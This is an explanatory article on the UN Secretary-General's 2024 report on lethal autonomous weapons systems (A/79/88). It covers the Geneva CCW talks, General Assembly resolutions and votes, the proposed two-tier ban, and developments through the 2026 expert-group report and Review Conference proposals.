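# The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on lethal autonomous weapons systems (A/79/88)

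## Why the General Assembly asked for the report (2013 to May 2024)

*Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (A/79/88) is a 179-page report from 2024 by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Paragraphs 4 to 87 summarise what governments told the UN, paragraphs 88 to 93 give Guterres's own conclusions, and two annexes reprint the replies. Until then, the main intergovernmental talks on these weapons had taken place in Geneva, under a treaty that some states have never joined and whose members can act only if none of them objects. The request for the report let every UN member state its position outside those talks, and Guterres used the report to repeat his call for a binding treaty by 2026.

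### The weapon and the rules that apply to it

When the report appeared, governments had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapons system. Some used the definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC defines such a system as a weapon that, after someone activates it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. UN resolutions add the word "lethal", although several states have objected that how deadly a weapon is depends on how people use it.

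A missile-defence battery is a familiar example. Once the crew switches it on, the radar detects an incoming missile, the software classifies it as a threat and the battery fires without anyone approving the shot. With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, a person picks the target. Several states told the UN that such batteries should not count as lethal autonomous weapons because they are defensive, run on deterministic algorithms and have caused no legal controversy in decades of use. The definition matters because it determines which existing weapons a treaty would cover.

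The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023), a statement on the Geneva talks, argues that this way of using force makes a weapon's effects hard to anticipate and control. That makes it harder for the user to obey international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Five rules of that law come up repeatedly.

- **Distinction.** The parties to a conflict must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and must not direct attacks at civilians.
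- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The answer can change from one hour to the next, which makes it hard to program in advance.
- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan an attack must take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if the target turns out to be wrong. With an autonomous weapon, the last chance to do so may be the moment of activation.
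- **Legal review.** Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. An unpredictable weapon is hard to review, and no rule lays down how to conduct a review or requires a state to publish the result.
- **The Martens clause.** Where no treaty covers a case, people remain under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Ethical objections enter the legal debate here, because a critic can argue that leaving the decision to kill to a machine offends public conscience even if the machine never hits a civilian.

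### Ten years of talks in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols each ban or restrict a kind of weapon. Its parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Expert talks began in May 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the debate since 2017. Despite its name, the group is a conference of governments. *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), explains that all the parties to the treaty belong to it. Other states, international organisations and campaigners may attend as observers, as Iran and Singapore did in 2023, but have no part in decisions.

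The group works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a text. The parties still agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018, added one in 2019 and endorsed all 11 that November. The principles affirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law applies in full to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that the CCW is the appropriate forum for the subject. They are not binding and do not identify any weapon that a state would have to give up.

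The group struggled to agree on anything more specific. In 2021 Russia, joined notably by India and Cuba, opposed most of the draft report, so the Belgian chair had to issue it as a personal summary. The next session opened in March 2022, weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and delegations spent the first two of the five days arguing about whether and how to meet. In July 2022 the group adopted a report, but only after deleting most of its substance. Boulanin writes that what remained was a recommendation to "intensify" the discussion in 2023.

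Despite the procedural disputes, positions had moved closer. At the 2021 talks, France and Germany distinguished between fully and partially autonomous systems, according to SWP (2022), a German foreign-policy institute. The following year they joined Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a paper to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022), which proposed banning lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and regulating other lethal systems with autonomous features. This is the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and limit the rest. According to Boulanin, most states could accept it by 2022, and even the United States, which preferred a list of good practices, said its proposal could be compatible with the two tiers. But states agreed only on the structure. Some governments wanted the tiers to restate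 existing law, while others wanted to add prohibitions on ethical and human rights grounds. The US-led group thought it premature to decide that the outcome should be a treaty.

In May 2023 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a text covering part of this. According to its *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), states must not use weapons of this type if they cannot use them in compliance with international humanitarian law. Where necessary, states should also restrict the types of target and the duration and geographical scope of a system's operation, and train the people who operate it.

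The 2024 SIPRI yearbook treats this language as a possible basis for two-tiered regulation. The ICRC also recognised a structure in it, but complained that the prohibition adds nothing to existing law because it gives no guidance on which weapons would fail the test. *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), by Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the legal-review provision, called the formula circular. That criticism is hard to dispute, since a state that believes its own weapons are lawful gives up nothing by accepting the formula. The expert group also failed to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and it dropped a requirement, supported by most delegations, that systems be predictable and explainable. The two tiers therefore had almost no content. The summary of states' views in A/79/88 cites these paragraphs in a footnote when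 it mentions "convergence around the two-tier approach".

That November the parties gave the group a new mandate, set out in the CCW's *Final report* (2023). Its members were to agree by consensus on what an "instrument" should contain, while leaving open what kind of instrument it would be. The group is to meet for ten days a year, finish preferably before the end of 2025, and report to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in 2026. An "instrument" can be a treaty or something much weaker. *Signs of Progress Towards LAWS Regulation* (2024), from GCSP, a Geneva security-policy centre, noted that states were already interpreting the mandate differently at the first session in March 2024. The meeting that adopted the mandate could not confirm its rules of procedure. Delegates discussed the mandate only behind closed doors, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, a newsletter by Reaching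 Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks.

### Why treaty supporters went to New York

Supporters of a treaty came to see the consensus rule as an obstacle. In *Killer Robots* (2024), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blamed the lack of progress mainly on the fact that one country can reject what every other country accepts. It accused a handful of major military powers of repeatedly using this power to block negotiations. In the General Assembly, all 193 UN members have a vote, and a majority can adopt a resolution over the objections of a few. Members can also raise matters that Human Rights Watch believed the Geneva talks had overlooked, such as human rights, proliferation and the risk of an arms race.

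Article 36 made the same case in June 2023, shortly after a session where the group, at Russia's insistence, ejected observer states and civil society on the last day. It urged governments to start building partnerships before the Assembly met in October. It also suggested that Russia, China, India and the United States had allowed any text at all because agreeing to nothing would have made a rival process more likely. This is a guess about their motives, but the November mandate is consistent with it, since it came about two weeks after the Assembly's disarmament committee had voted to take up the subject.

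Some of the coalition already existed. Seventy states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the Assembly in October 2022. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument, and 15 Caribbean states issued their own declaration that September.

In July 2023 Guterres published the United Nations policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*, in which he described machines with the power to take lives without human involvement as "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". The brief recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. Following the two-tier approach, the instrument would prohibit systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. Campaigners took up the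 call at once. WILPF UK (2023), a branch of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, listed responding to it among its reasons for a General Assembly resolution.

On 5 October 2023 Guterres repeated the deadline together with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the Red Cross committee. Their appeal, the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, is more specific than the July brief. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and gives control by machine-learning algorithms as an example. It describes the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral line not to be crossed. For other autonomous weapons it proposes limits on where, when and for how long armed forces use them, on their targets and on the scale of force, together with effective human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off in time. The two leaders also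 answered the objection that existing law is enough. General rules do apply, they argued, but without a specific agreement states can hold different views about how. (They renewed the appeal in August 2026, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.)

### Resolution 78/241

Austria tabled the draft in the First Committee, the General Assembly committee on disarmament and international security, with 42 co-sponsors. In paragraph 2 of the final text, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek the views of member and observer states on how to address the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns and on the role of humans in the use of force. He was then to submit a "substantive report reflecting the full range of views received", with the views in an annex. In paragraph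 3 the Assembly asked him to invite the views of international and regional organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and to include those in the annex. As a result, Guterres's summary draws only on the states' replies, and the other views appear only in the annex.

The resolution neither mandates negotiations nor creates a new body. Its preamble recognises Guterres's efforts under the New Agenda for Peace but does not mention the 2026 date. Paragraph 1 directs attention "in particular" to the expert group in Geneva, and paragraph 4 puts the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for the following year. In *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots conceded that the text did not go far enough to call for negotiations. The resolution's limited demands probably explain much of its support.

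| | First Committee, 1 November 2023 | General Assembly, 22 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 164 | 152 |
| Against | 5: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Abstaining | 8: China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 11: the same eight, plus Madagascar, Niger and South Sudan |

The drop from 164 to 152 votes in favour mostly reflects which members voted rather than a loss of support. The UN General Assembly roll call lists 26 members as not voting, including five that had sponsored the draft (Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, Fiji and Sierra Leone).

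The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) records the reasons that governments gave at the November meeting. Russia's objections went furthest. Its delegate called the expert group the sole ideal forum and said that the draft would fragment the discussion. He also called the text unbalanced because it discussed only the risks of such weapons, which he said can be more effective than a human operator and make fewer errors. He said that international law already applied and needed no adaptation, and that Russia opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. India objected that parallel mandates would duplicate effort.

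Most of the abstainers who spoke also defended the Geneva forum. China expected a new discussion in the Assembly to do harm, and complained that the draft confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons". Israel warned against a parallel forum. Iran, which is not a party to the CCW, objected to the undefined terminology, to a reference to human rights and to praise for a conference that had excluded some member states. Türkiye's delegate said that weapons without meaningful human control conflict with humanitarian law, but held that existing law should be enough to deal with them.

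Many supporters agreed with the opponents about the forum. The United States voted in favour but rejected a parallel process or anything else that would undermine the expert group's central role. Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea made similar points. South Africa voted for the resolution but abstained on paragraph 2, which requested the report, because it thought the parties had already made their views known in Geneva. Other states wanted a wider debate. Brazil thought the group might benefit from fresher views, and Egypt blamed the group's minimal progress on states that believed they could keep absolute dominance in the field. The 164 votes therefore show support for seeking views on these weapons. Fewer countries supported a treaty; Human Rights Watch put the number at more than 100.

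The committee also voted on 11 paragraphs separately. Paragraph 2, the request for a report, passed by 150 votes to none, with 16 abstentions; not even Russia voted against it. Belarus, Mali and Russia voted against paragraph 3, the invitation to the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry.

### Collecting the views

On 1 February 2024 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs sent a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note, to all member and observer states. It sent similar notes and letters to the organisations and groups covered by paragraph 3. The annexes reproduce the replies that arrived by 25 May 2024. The Office said it would post later replies on its website, in the original language only.

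## What the report found and what Guterres recommended (August 2024)

The UN released an advance copy of A/79/88 on 6 August 2024, although the document is dated 1 July. The summary of states' views takes up about 13 of its 179 pages. It names countries only as hosts of conferences and does not attribute opinions to specific governments. It attributes positions to "States", "many States", "several States" or "some States", or to nobody, as in "the view was expressed", and does not give the number of governments each phrase covers.

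Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, sorted 58 replies from states and groups of states in its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). It found support for a standard of human control in 36 replies, support for a binding treaty in 35, the view that the CCW is the right forum in 27, and a reference to the need for a ban on targeting people in 12. The United Nations summary attributes the positions on human control and the CCW to "many States", but those on the treaty and the ban only to "several States". It therefore uses "many" for a view found in 27 replies and "several" for views found in 35 and 12. The comparison is imperfect, since a campaign did the sorting and included some replies that the annexes do not reprint, such as one from Brazil. Even so, the summary is a good guide to the range of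 views but not to how many states held each one.

### What states agreed on

States agreed most firmly on law and responsibility. They held that international law, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law, human rights law and criminal law, applies in full to these weapons. They also held that people are responsible for what a weapon does and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. Several added that commanders are accountable for force used under their command, whether by a soldier or a machine. Most of this repeats the 2019 guiding principles.

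Agreement on human control went a little further. Paragraph 13 lists what people would need to keep:

- enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law
- the ability to exercise judgement to the extent that humanitarian law requires
- the ability to limit the weapon's tasks and types of target
- the ability to limit how long, where and on what scale it operates
- the ability to change its objective or mission
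- the ability to interrupt it or switch it off

The list does not require a person to approve each shot. Someone who understands a weapon, confines it and can stop it has control in this sense, even if the weapon picks its own targets. However, several states insisted that control takes more than nominal input, meaning input that makes no real difference to which target the weapon selects or attacks. Governments disagree about how much judgement the law requires, so the item on judgement leaves the main question open.

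### What the two tiers would contain

"Many States" supported the two-tier approach, and the summary gives both tiers more content than the Geneva group's text of 2023 had.

Many states wanted the prohibited tier to include weapons that operate completely outside human control and weapons that nobody could operate in accordance with humanitarian law. Paragraph 76 lists features that would make a weapon unlawful. Some repeat existing law, such as the bans on attacking civilians and on weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause superfluous injury. Others concern the machine's abilities, such as whether it can distinguish combatants from civilians and determine that damage to civilian objects would be excessive. The rest concern the people using it, who must be able to predict, understand, explain, limit and control the weapon's effects.

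The features about the machine's abilities are the hardest to apply. A missile-defence gun, for example, does not weigh civilian damage against military advantage. The states' list does not settle whether the weapon itself must make that assessment or a commander can make it before switching the weapon on. The ban would probably cover most autonomous weapons now in service in the first case, but far fewer in the second. In its submission, reprinted in the second annex, the Red Cross placed the duty on people. In its view, the law requires human control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon at every stage.

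Several states would also prohibit weapons designed to target humans directly, even weapons that never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

For everything else, the proposals in paragraphs 78 to 82 are limits on use and duties of care. States suggested restricting targets to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, which would exclude bridges and houses that become military objectives only through their use. They also proposed limits on the duration, area and scale of an operation and on the number of attacks, along with mechanisms to destroy or deactivate the weapon. Before use, states would conduct legal reviews and risk assessments, train operators, and rigorously test the weapon in the circumstances it is likely to meet. Some replies also included proposals for states to register and track these weapons.

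One proposal in paragraph 81, requiring human approval of any decision to use force, does not fit with the others. If a person had to approve every attack, the weapon would no longer be autonomous under the Red Cross definition, while a cap on the number of attacks makes sense mainly for a weapon that attacks without that approval. The second tier is therefore a collection of suggestions from different governments, and a treaty could not simply adopt them all.

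### Where states disagreed

Some governments thought a definition would be useful, while others saw no need for an exact one before negotiations begin. They differed over whether a lethal autonomous weapon must involve artificial intelligence. They also disagreed about the word "lethal", for both legal and practical reasons. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) of the Geneva session later that August, some delegations wanted to keep the word so that a ban would not cover defensive systems.

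The summary also records the opinion that "meaningful human control" is not a useful focus and that no single standard would be appropriate. Another reply described human control as a possible means of obeying the law, not an end in itself.

States were also split over the treaty. Several called for negotiations, while several thought existing humanitarian law was sufficient. Others wanted a shared understanding of existing law first, or would accept either a political or a legal instrument. Some supporters of a treaty were willing to use voluntary measures in the meantime. Several states feared that a process outside the Geneva group would fragment the work, while several saw advantages in discussing the subject elsewhere, especially if that supported the group.

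### How far Guterres went beyond the replies

Guterres gives his own views in paragraphs 88 to 93. He starts with what he sees as points of agreement, but his account of them does not always closely match the summary.

In paragraph 88, Guterres reports "widespread concern" that these weapons could change warfare significantly and "may strain or even erode existing legal frameworks". Concern may well have been widespread, but he had already used the second phrase in *A New Agenda for Peace*, his July 2023 policy brief, about half a year before the UN asked governments for their views. Nothing in the summary is as strong. Several states said the weapons make it harder to comply with the law, and others thought the existing framework adequate.

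Guterres's statement in paragraph 89 that there is "widespread recognition" of the need for human control is better supported, because this is one of only four positions the report attributes to "many States". The others are the two-tier approach, the suitability of the Geneva group, and the ban on weapons that are beyond human control or cannot comply with the law. He does not mention the objection to human control as a legal standard.

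Guterres's call for a treaty by 2026 goes further than the replies as a whole. The summary records only that several states "made reference" to his deadline, which does not mean that they endorsed it. In paragraph 93 he writes of "the need for new prohibitions and regulations" as if nobody disputed it. His conclusions mention neither the governments that see no such need nor the weapons' possible benefits, such as greater precision, less risk to soldiers and fewer errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. The summary has one paragraph on these benefits, after 34 on challenges and concerns.

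Guterres was entitled to argue for a treaty, and he put his conclusions in a separate section, but some readers attribute them to the states. Stop Killer Robots' *Next steps for treaty on killer robots laid out in UN Secretary-General* (2024) said the report reflected that existing international law is insufficient, and added that the contributions of states and experts had "categorically demonstrated" this. Guterres and many governments do hold that view, but paragraph 72 records that several other governments told him the opposite. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, an article for the Arms Control Association's magazine, were more careful, noting that he had emphasised common ground while states remained divided over how to respond.

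### What the proposed ban would cover

The report gives more than one account of what a treaty should ban. In paragraph 90, Guterres calls for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons "that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used" in line with humanitarian law, and for regulation of all other autonomous weapons. The natural reading of "and" is that the ban covers only weapons that meet both conditions. In paragraph 75, many states treat either condition as sufficient grounds for a ban.

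The July 2023 brief was worded slightly differently. It had a comma and the word "which" between the two conditions, so a reader could take the second as a comment on the first, meaning that weapons without human control cannot comply with the law. Several states believe that compliance requires human control, and if that is true of every such weapon, the choice between "and" and "or" matters much less. But a government that disagrees can argue that its uncontrolled weapon is lawful and so falls outside the ban. The wording may have changed only for style. The chair of the Geneva group avoided the problem in his August 2024 draft, which prohibits weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law in one sentence and weapons without appropriate control or human judgement in another.

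According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a 2022 Chinese working paper defined the weapons to be prohibited by five traits: lethality, full autonomy with no possibility of intervention, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effects and uncontrolled evolution. A weapon must have all five to be prohibited, which narrows the ban so much that a working off switch is enough to exempt a weapon.

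Paragraph 89 is much broader. In it, Guterres writes that international law should ban machines with the "power and discretion to take human lives". The 2024 text drops the qualification "without human involvement", which was in the 2023 version. He does not explain what counts as discretion. He has since used narrower wording, objecting in a July 2026 remark quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) to machines that take a life "without human control and judgement".

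Three examples show why these differences matter. The first is an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles while its crew watches and can switch it off. The second is a drone that hunts tanks for one hour inside a set area of open desert, with no radio link after launch. The third is a drone that picks out people who appear to be carrying rifles, while an operator watches on a screen and can call it back.

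| | Ban if the weapon lacks control **and** cannot be lawful (Guterres, paragraph 90) | Ban if **either** is true (many states, paragraph 75) | Ban if the machine has "power and discretion" to kill (Guterres, paragraph 89) | Ban if it targets people (several states, paragraph 77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence gun | Regulate | Regulate | Probably regulate | Regulate |
| Tank-hunting drone | Regulate | Depends on whether limits set in advance count as control | Arguably ban | Regulate |
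| Person-selecting drone | Regulate | Ban if it cannot comply with the law | Ban | Ban |

The gun is the easy case because it has human oversight and targets missiles. The danger for its owners is in the second tier, where a rule requiring a human to approve every decision to fire could make the gun too slow to be useful.

The word "and" in Guterres's formula matters for the tank-hunting drone. Nobody can supervise or recall the drone after launch, so it lacks two of the abilities listed in paragraph 13. Its user chose the target type, area and time, but whether that amounts to control is debatable. If it does not, the states' version would ban the drone. Guterres's formula would still only regulate it, provided it could be used lawfully, as it probably could in an empty desert.

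Even there, the legal position is less certain than it looks. The ICRC (2026) points out in a position paper that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object selected, so nobody can fully meet it when the weapon is activated. If that is right, limits on area and time help but are not enough, because either the drone or a person must be able to complete the verification after launch.

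The person-selecting drone is the most awkward case for Guterres. In paragraph 90 he calls the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed", and this drone crosses it. But the treaty wording he proposes earlier in the same paragraph does not mention targeting people. It would regulate the drone rather than ban it, because an operator is watching and the drone therefore does not function without oversight. This would be true even if the drone could not reliably recognise a fighter who was wounded or trying to surrender, although attacking such a person would still be illegal under existing law.

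The Red Cross closed this gap in its submission by proposing a ban on any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the presence of a person, or whose target profile (the generalised description that the sensors look for) represents a person. It argued that such a profile is unlikely to account for all the signs that someone is protected from attack. It also held that killing a person on the basis of a machine process undermines the victim's dignity and the human agency of whoever uses the weapon.

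Guterres's omission does not appear to be an oversight, because his October 2023 appeal with the ICRC has the same gap. That appeal states the moral line, but the only ban it specifies is on weapons with unpredictable effects. Their renewed appeal of August 2026, also published by the ICRC, mentions the line again and then asks for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" without saying that one of them should protect people from autonomous targeting. One possible explanation is that a ban on targeting people had less support. "Many States" backed a ban on weapons that escape human control, whereas only about a fifth of the replies in the campaign's count referred to a ban on targeting people.

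### Where the talks should take place

Guterres was cautious about the choice of forum. In paragraph 91 he called on the parties to the CCW to fulfil the expert group's mandate "as soon as possible", and on all other states to take part as observers and consider joining the CCW. In paragraph 92 he encouraged the General Assembly, which he described as a place for inclusive discussion with "near universal membership", to keep considering the subject and stay informed about the work in Geneva. He said states "could consider" informal consultations on the matters in the report, and pointed to the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders that September, as a chance to build momentum. He did not ask states to move negotiations to New York or indicate where they should conclude the treaty he wanted by 2026.

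The expert group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and its report was not due until 2026, the year of Guterres's deadline. To meet that deadline in Geneva, the parties would have had to agree on the elements of an instrument, decide to make it binding, negotiate it and adopt it, all by consensus.

On 26 August 2024 Human Rights Watch announced that states needed to open negotiations in a new forum to meet the deadline, a conclusion Guterres had avoided. It had already told him in its submission that the CCW "has run its course" and that processes outside it could produce a strong treaty in 15 months or less. The announcement quoted his praise of the Assembly in support but left out his request that the parties finish their work in Geneva. On the day of the advance release, the newsletter spoileralerts had gone further, writing in *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should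 be banned* that the report encouraged the Assembly to address the issues "in parallel to existing discussions". Guterres did want discussion in both places, but he did not propose a rival negotiation.

The annexes also included GCSP's case for staying in Geneva. GCSP told Guterres that the expert group offered the most realistic chance of a binding ban, and that a parallel process started too early was unlikely to bring in all the major states. It expected a large majority to support negotiations in the General Assembly if the group failed. Guterres's recommendations are closer to this advice than to Human Rights Watch's.

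The expert group met from 26 to 30 August, and many delegations welcomed the report. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) quotes Pakistan citing it as a reason to fulfil the mandate quickly. The session's Dutch chair wrote in his summary that delegations had recognised Guterres's call to work towards further codification of international law "under the CCW". But Guterres had asked states to "use every opportunity" to make progress on codification, without naming a forum. Varella, who writes for Reaching Critical Will, instead quoted Guterres's sentence about near universal membership and urged states to adopt a resolution that year mandating negotiations in the General Assembly.

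## What happened to the recommendation (September 2024 to December 2026)

By early December 2026, governments had not formally begun to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They had agreed on a working definition, a set of rules with no settled legal status, and two more years of talks in Geneva. The General Assembly moved towards Guterres's position faster than the CCW did, but it kept sending the work back to the CCW, where Russia and the United States could each block it.

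### The General Assembly's response

The Assembly responded to the report in resolution 79/62 of 2 December 2024. The First Committee had approved the draft by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and 166 members voted for it in the full Assembly. The Assembly noted the report "with appreciation" and invited the parties to the CCW to take it into account. It also found a "broadly shared view" in the replies that states should address the concerns about these weapons "with utmost urgency", in particular through the expert group in Geneva.

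The preamble also notes Guterres's repeated calls for a binding two-tier instrument, which the 2023 resolution had not mentioned. Noting the calls did not amount to endorsing them, and the members left out his 2026 deadline. The only date they set was the end of 2025, the expert group's existing target.

The General Assembly did adopt one of Guterres's smaller suggestions, to hold informal consultations on the report. These took place over two days in New York in May 2025 and were open to every UN member, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry. The Assembly asked participants to discuss the full range of views in the report, including proposals that the expert group had not examined in detail. It also required the consultations to support the group's mandate and gave them no power to draft or decide anything. The consultations widened the debate without starting a second negotiation,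 roughly as Guterres had recommended.

Resolution 80/57 followed in 2025 and another draft in October 2026. The First Committee's votes on the four texts were as follows.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (resolution 78/241) | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 (resolution 79/62) | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 (resolution 80/57) | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 (draft resolution) | 163 | 5 | 9 |

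Support was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, although the request was much more demanding. States voted in 2023 to collect opinions, whereas in 2026, according to Løvold's article *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (spoileralerts newsletter, 2026), they voted to urge the parties to the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". That is the closest the committee has come to Guterres's recommendation, although an "instrument" need not be a treaty.

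The five states that voted no in 2026 were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Only Belarus and Russia had also voted no in the committee in 2023. India, Mali and Niger had voted no then, but did not in 2026. Israel and North Korea had abstained in 2023, and the United States had voted yes. The 2026 draft kept the talks in Geneva, as the American delegation had insisted in 2023, so the choice of forum can hardly explain the change in the American vote.

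### The rolling text

In Geneva, the expert group worked from a draft by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. He introduced this "rolling text" at the second session of 2024 and revised it from session to session. When he presented the result two years later, he said the draft had moved delegations from political positions to legal, military and technical detail (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

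By September 2025 the talks were detailed enough for delegations to spend the session on the definition and on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). On the last day, Brazil read a statement for 42 states. They called the text unfinished but a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and said they were ready to begin negotiating "within the CCW".

The parties did not take up the offer that November. They had cut their annual meeting from three days to one, and it lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. They skipped the general debate and set the dates of the 2026 sessions.

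Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft still kept growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states in favour by September 2026, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. Those 70 are more than half of the convention's 128 parties, which would be enough to open negotiations if the parties decided by majority. There were fewer opponents, but one of them, Russia, spoke more often than any other delegation at the March 2026 session.

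On 25 August 2026, six days before the final session, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed their appeal, calling the group's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations. Guterres was asking states to start negotiating a treaty four months before his deadline for finishing it.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains the first definition of a lethal autonomous weapons system that the parties to the CCW have agreed on. The definition, in paragraph 25, covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without an operator intervening. It resembles the Red Cross definition but adds lethality.

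Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood the paragraph. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, he said that the test is what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals based on its purpose or primary function. Being defensive therefore does not exempt a missile-defence gun that could also shoot down a crewed aircraft.

He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the machine selects which objects to hit, the weapon is within the definition. A drone that hunts for any tank within a set area would be covered, but apparently not if it were sent against one column that officers had already identified.

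Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that the definition leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, which limited the definition to parts that the weapon needs in order to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network where one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and whichever launcher is nearest fires, the parts of "the weapon" can change from one attack to the next. States might then have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari expects the dispute to return in any negotiation.

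The rules follow the two-tier structure only loosely, but they go much further than what the group achieved in 2023. According to the chair, they affirm humanitarian law and related prohibitions and regulations, and require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with that law. They also include measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and keep people accountable, and they require that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

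It is less clear whether the text creates any new law. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the text reflects existing obligations and binds each state only as far as its own treaties do. It added that the references to control and human judgement set no new standard, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. If other governments read the text the same way, the prohibited tier covers only weapons that were already illegal.

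The draft before the delegations at the final session omitted two proposals from A/79/88: a ban on targeting people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC (2026) repeated its call for the ban and asked for the rule in its paper for that session. Under this draft, a drone that selects people as targets, which crosses Guterres's "moral line", would be legal wherever its user could comply with existing law.

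In the last days, the United States and Russia also forced the removal of several safeguards from the draft, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). A longer summary, InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), adds that the two delegations proposed changes for about 15 hours behind closed doors. Each had around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other participants, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The draft lost its requirements that systems work predictably and reliably, as well as a reference to ethical considerations. The investigation relied on documents and on three people familiar with the talks. A week later, Austria's delegate publicly confirmed the outline, complaining of deleted paragraphs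 and "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

Campaigners accepted the weakened text as a starting point. During the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and warned that a weaker text would undo their progress. Three days after the adoption, Human Rights Watch called the result "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations" in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The change of tone is understandable, since the Review Conference in November was the year's last chance to win a negotiating mandate.

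### Rival proposals for the Review Conference

The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse their text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. States then proposed very different plans.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of that period. Both plans would have missed Guterres's deadline but aimed for the kind of treaty he had asked for, because a protocol to the CCW legally binds the states that join it.

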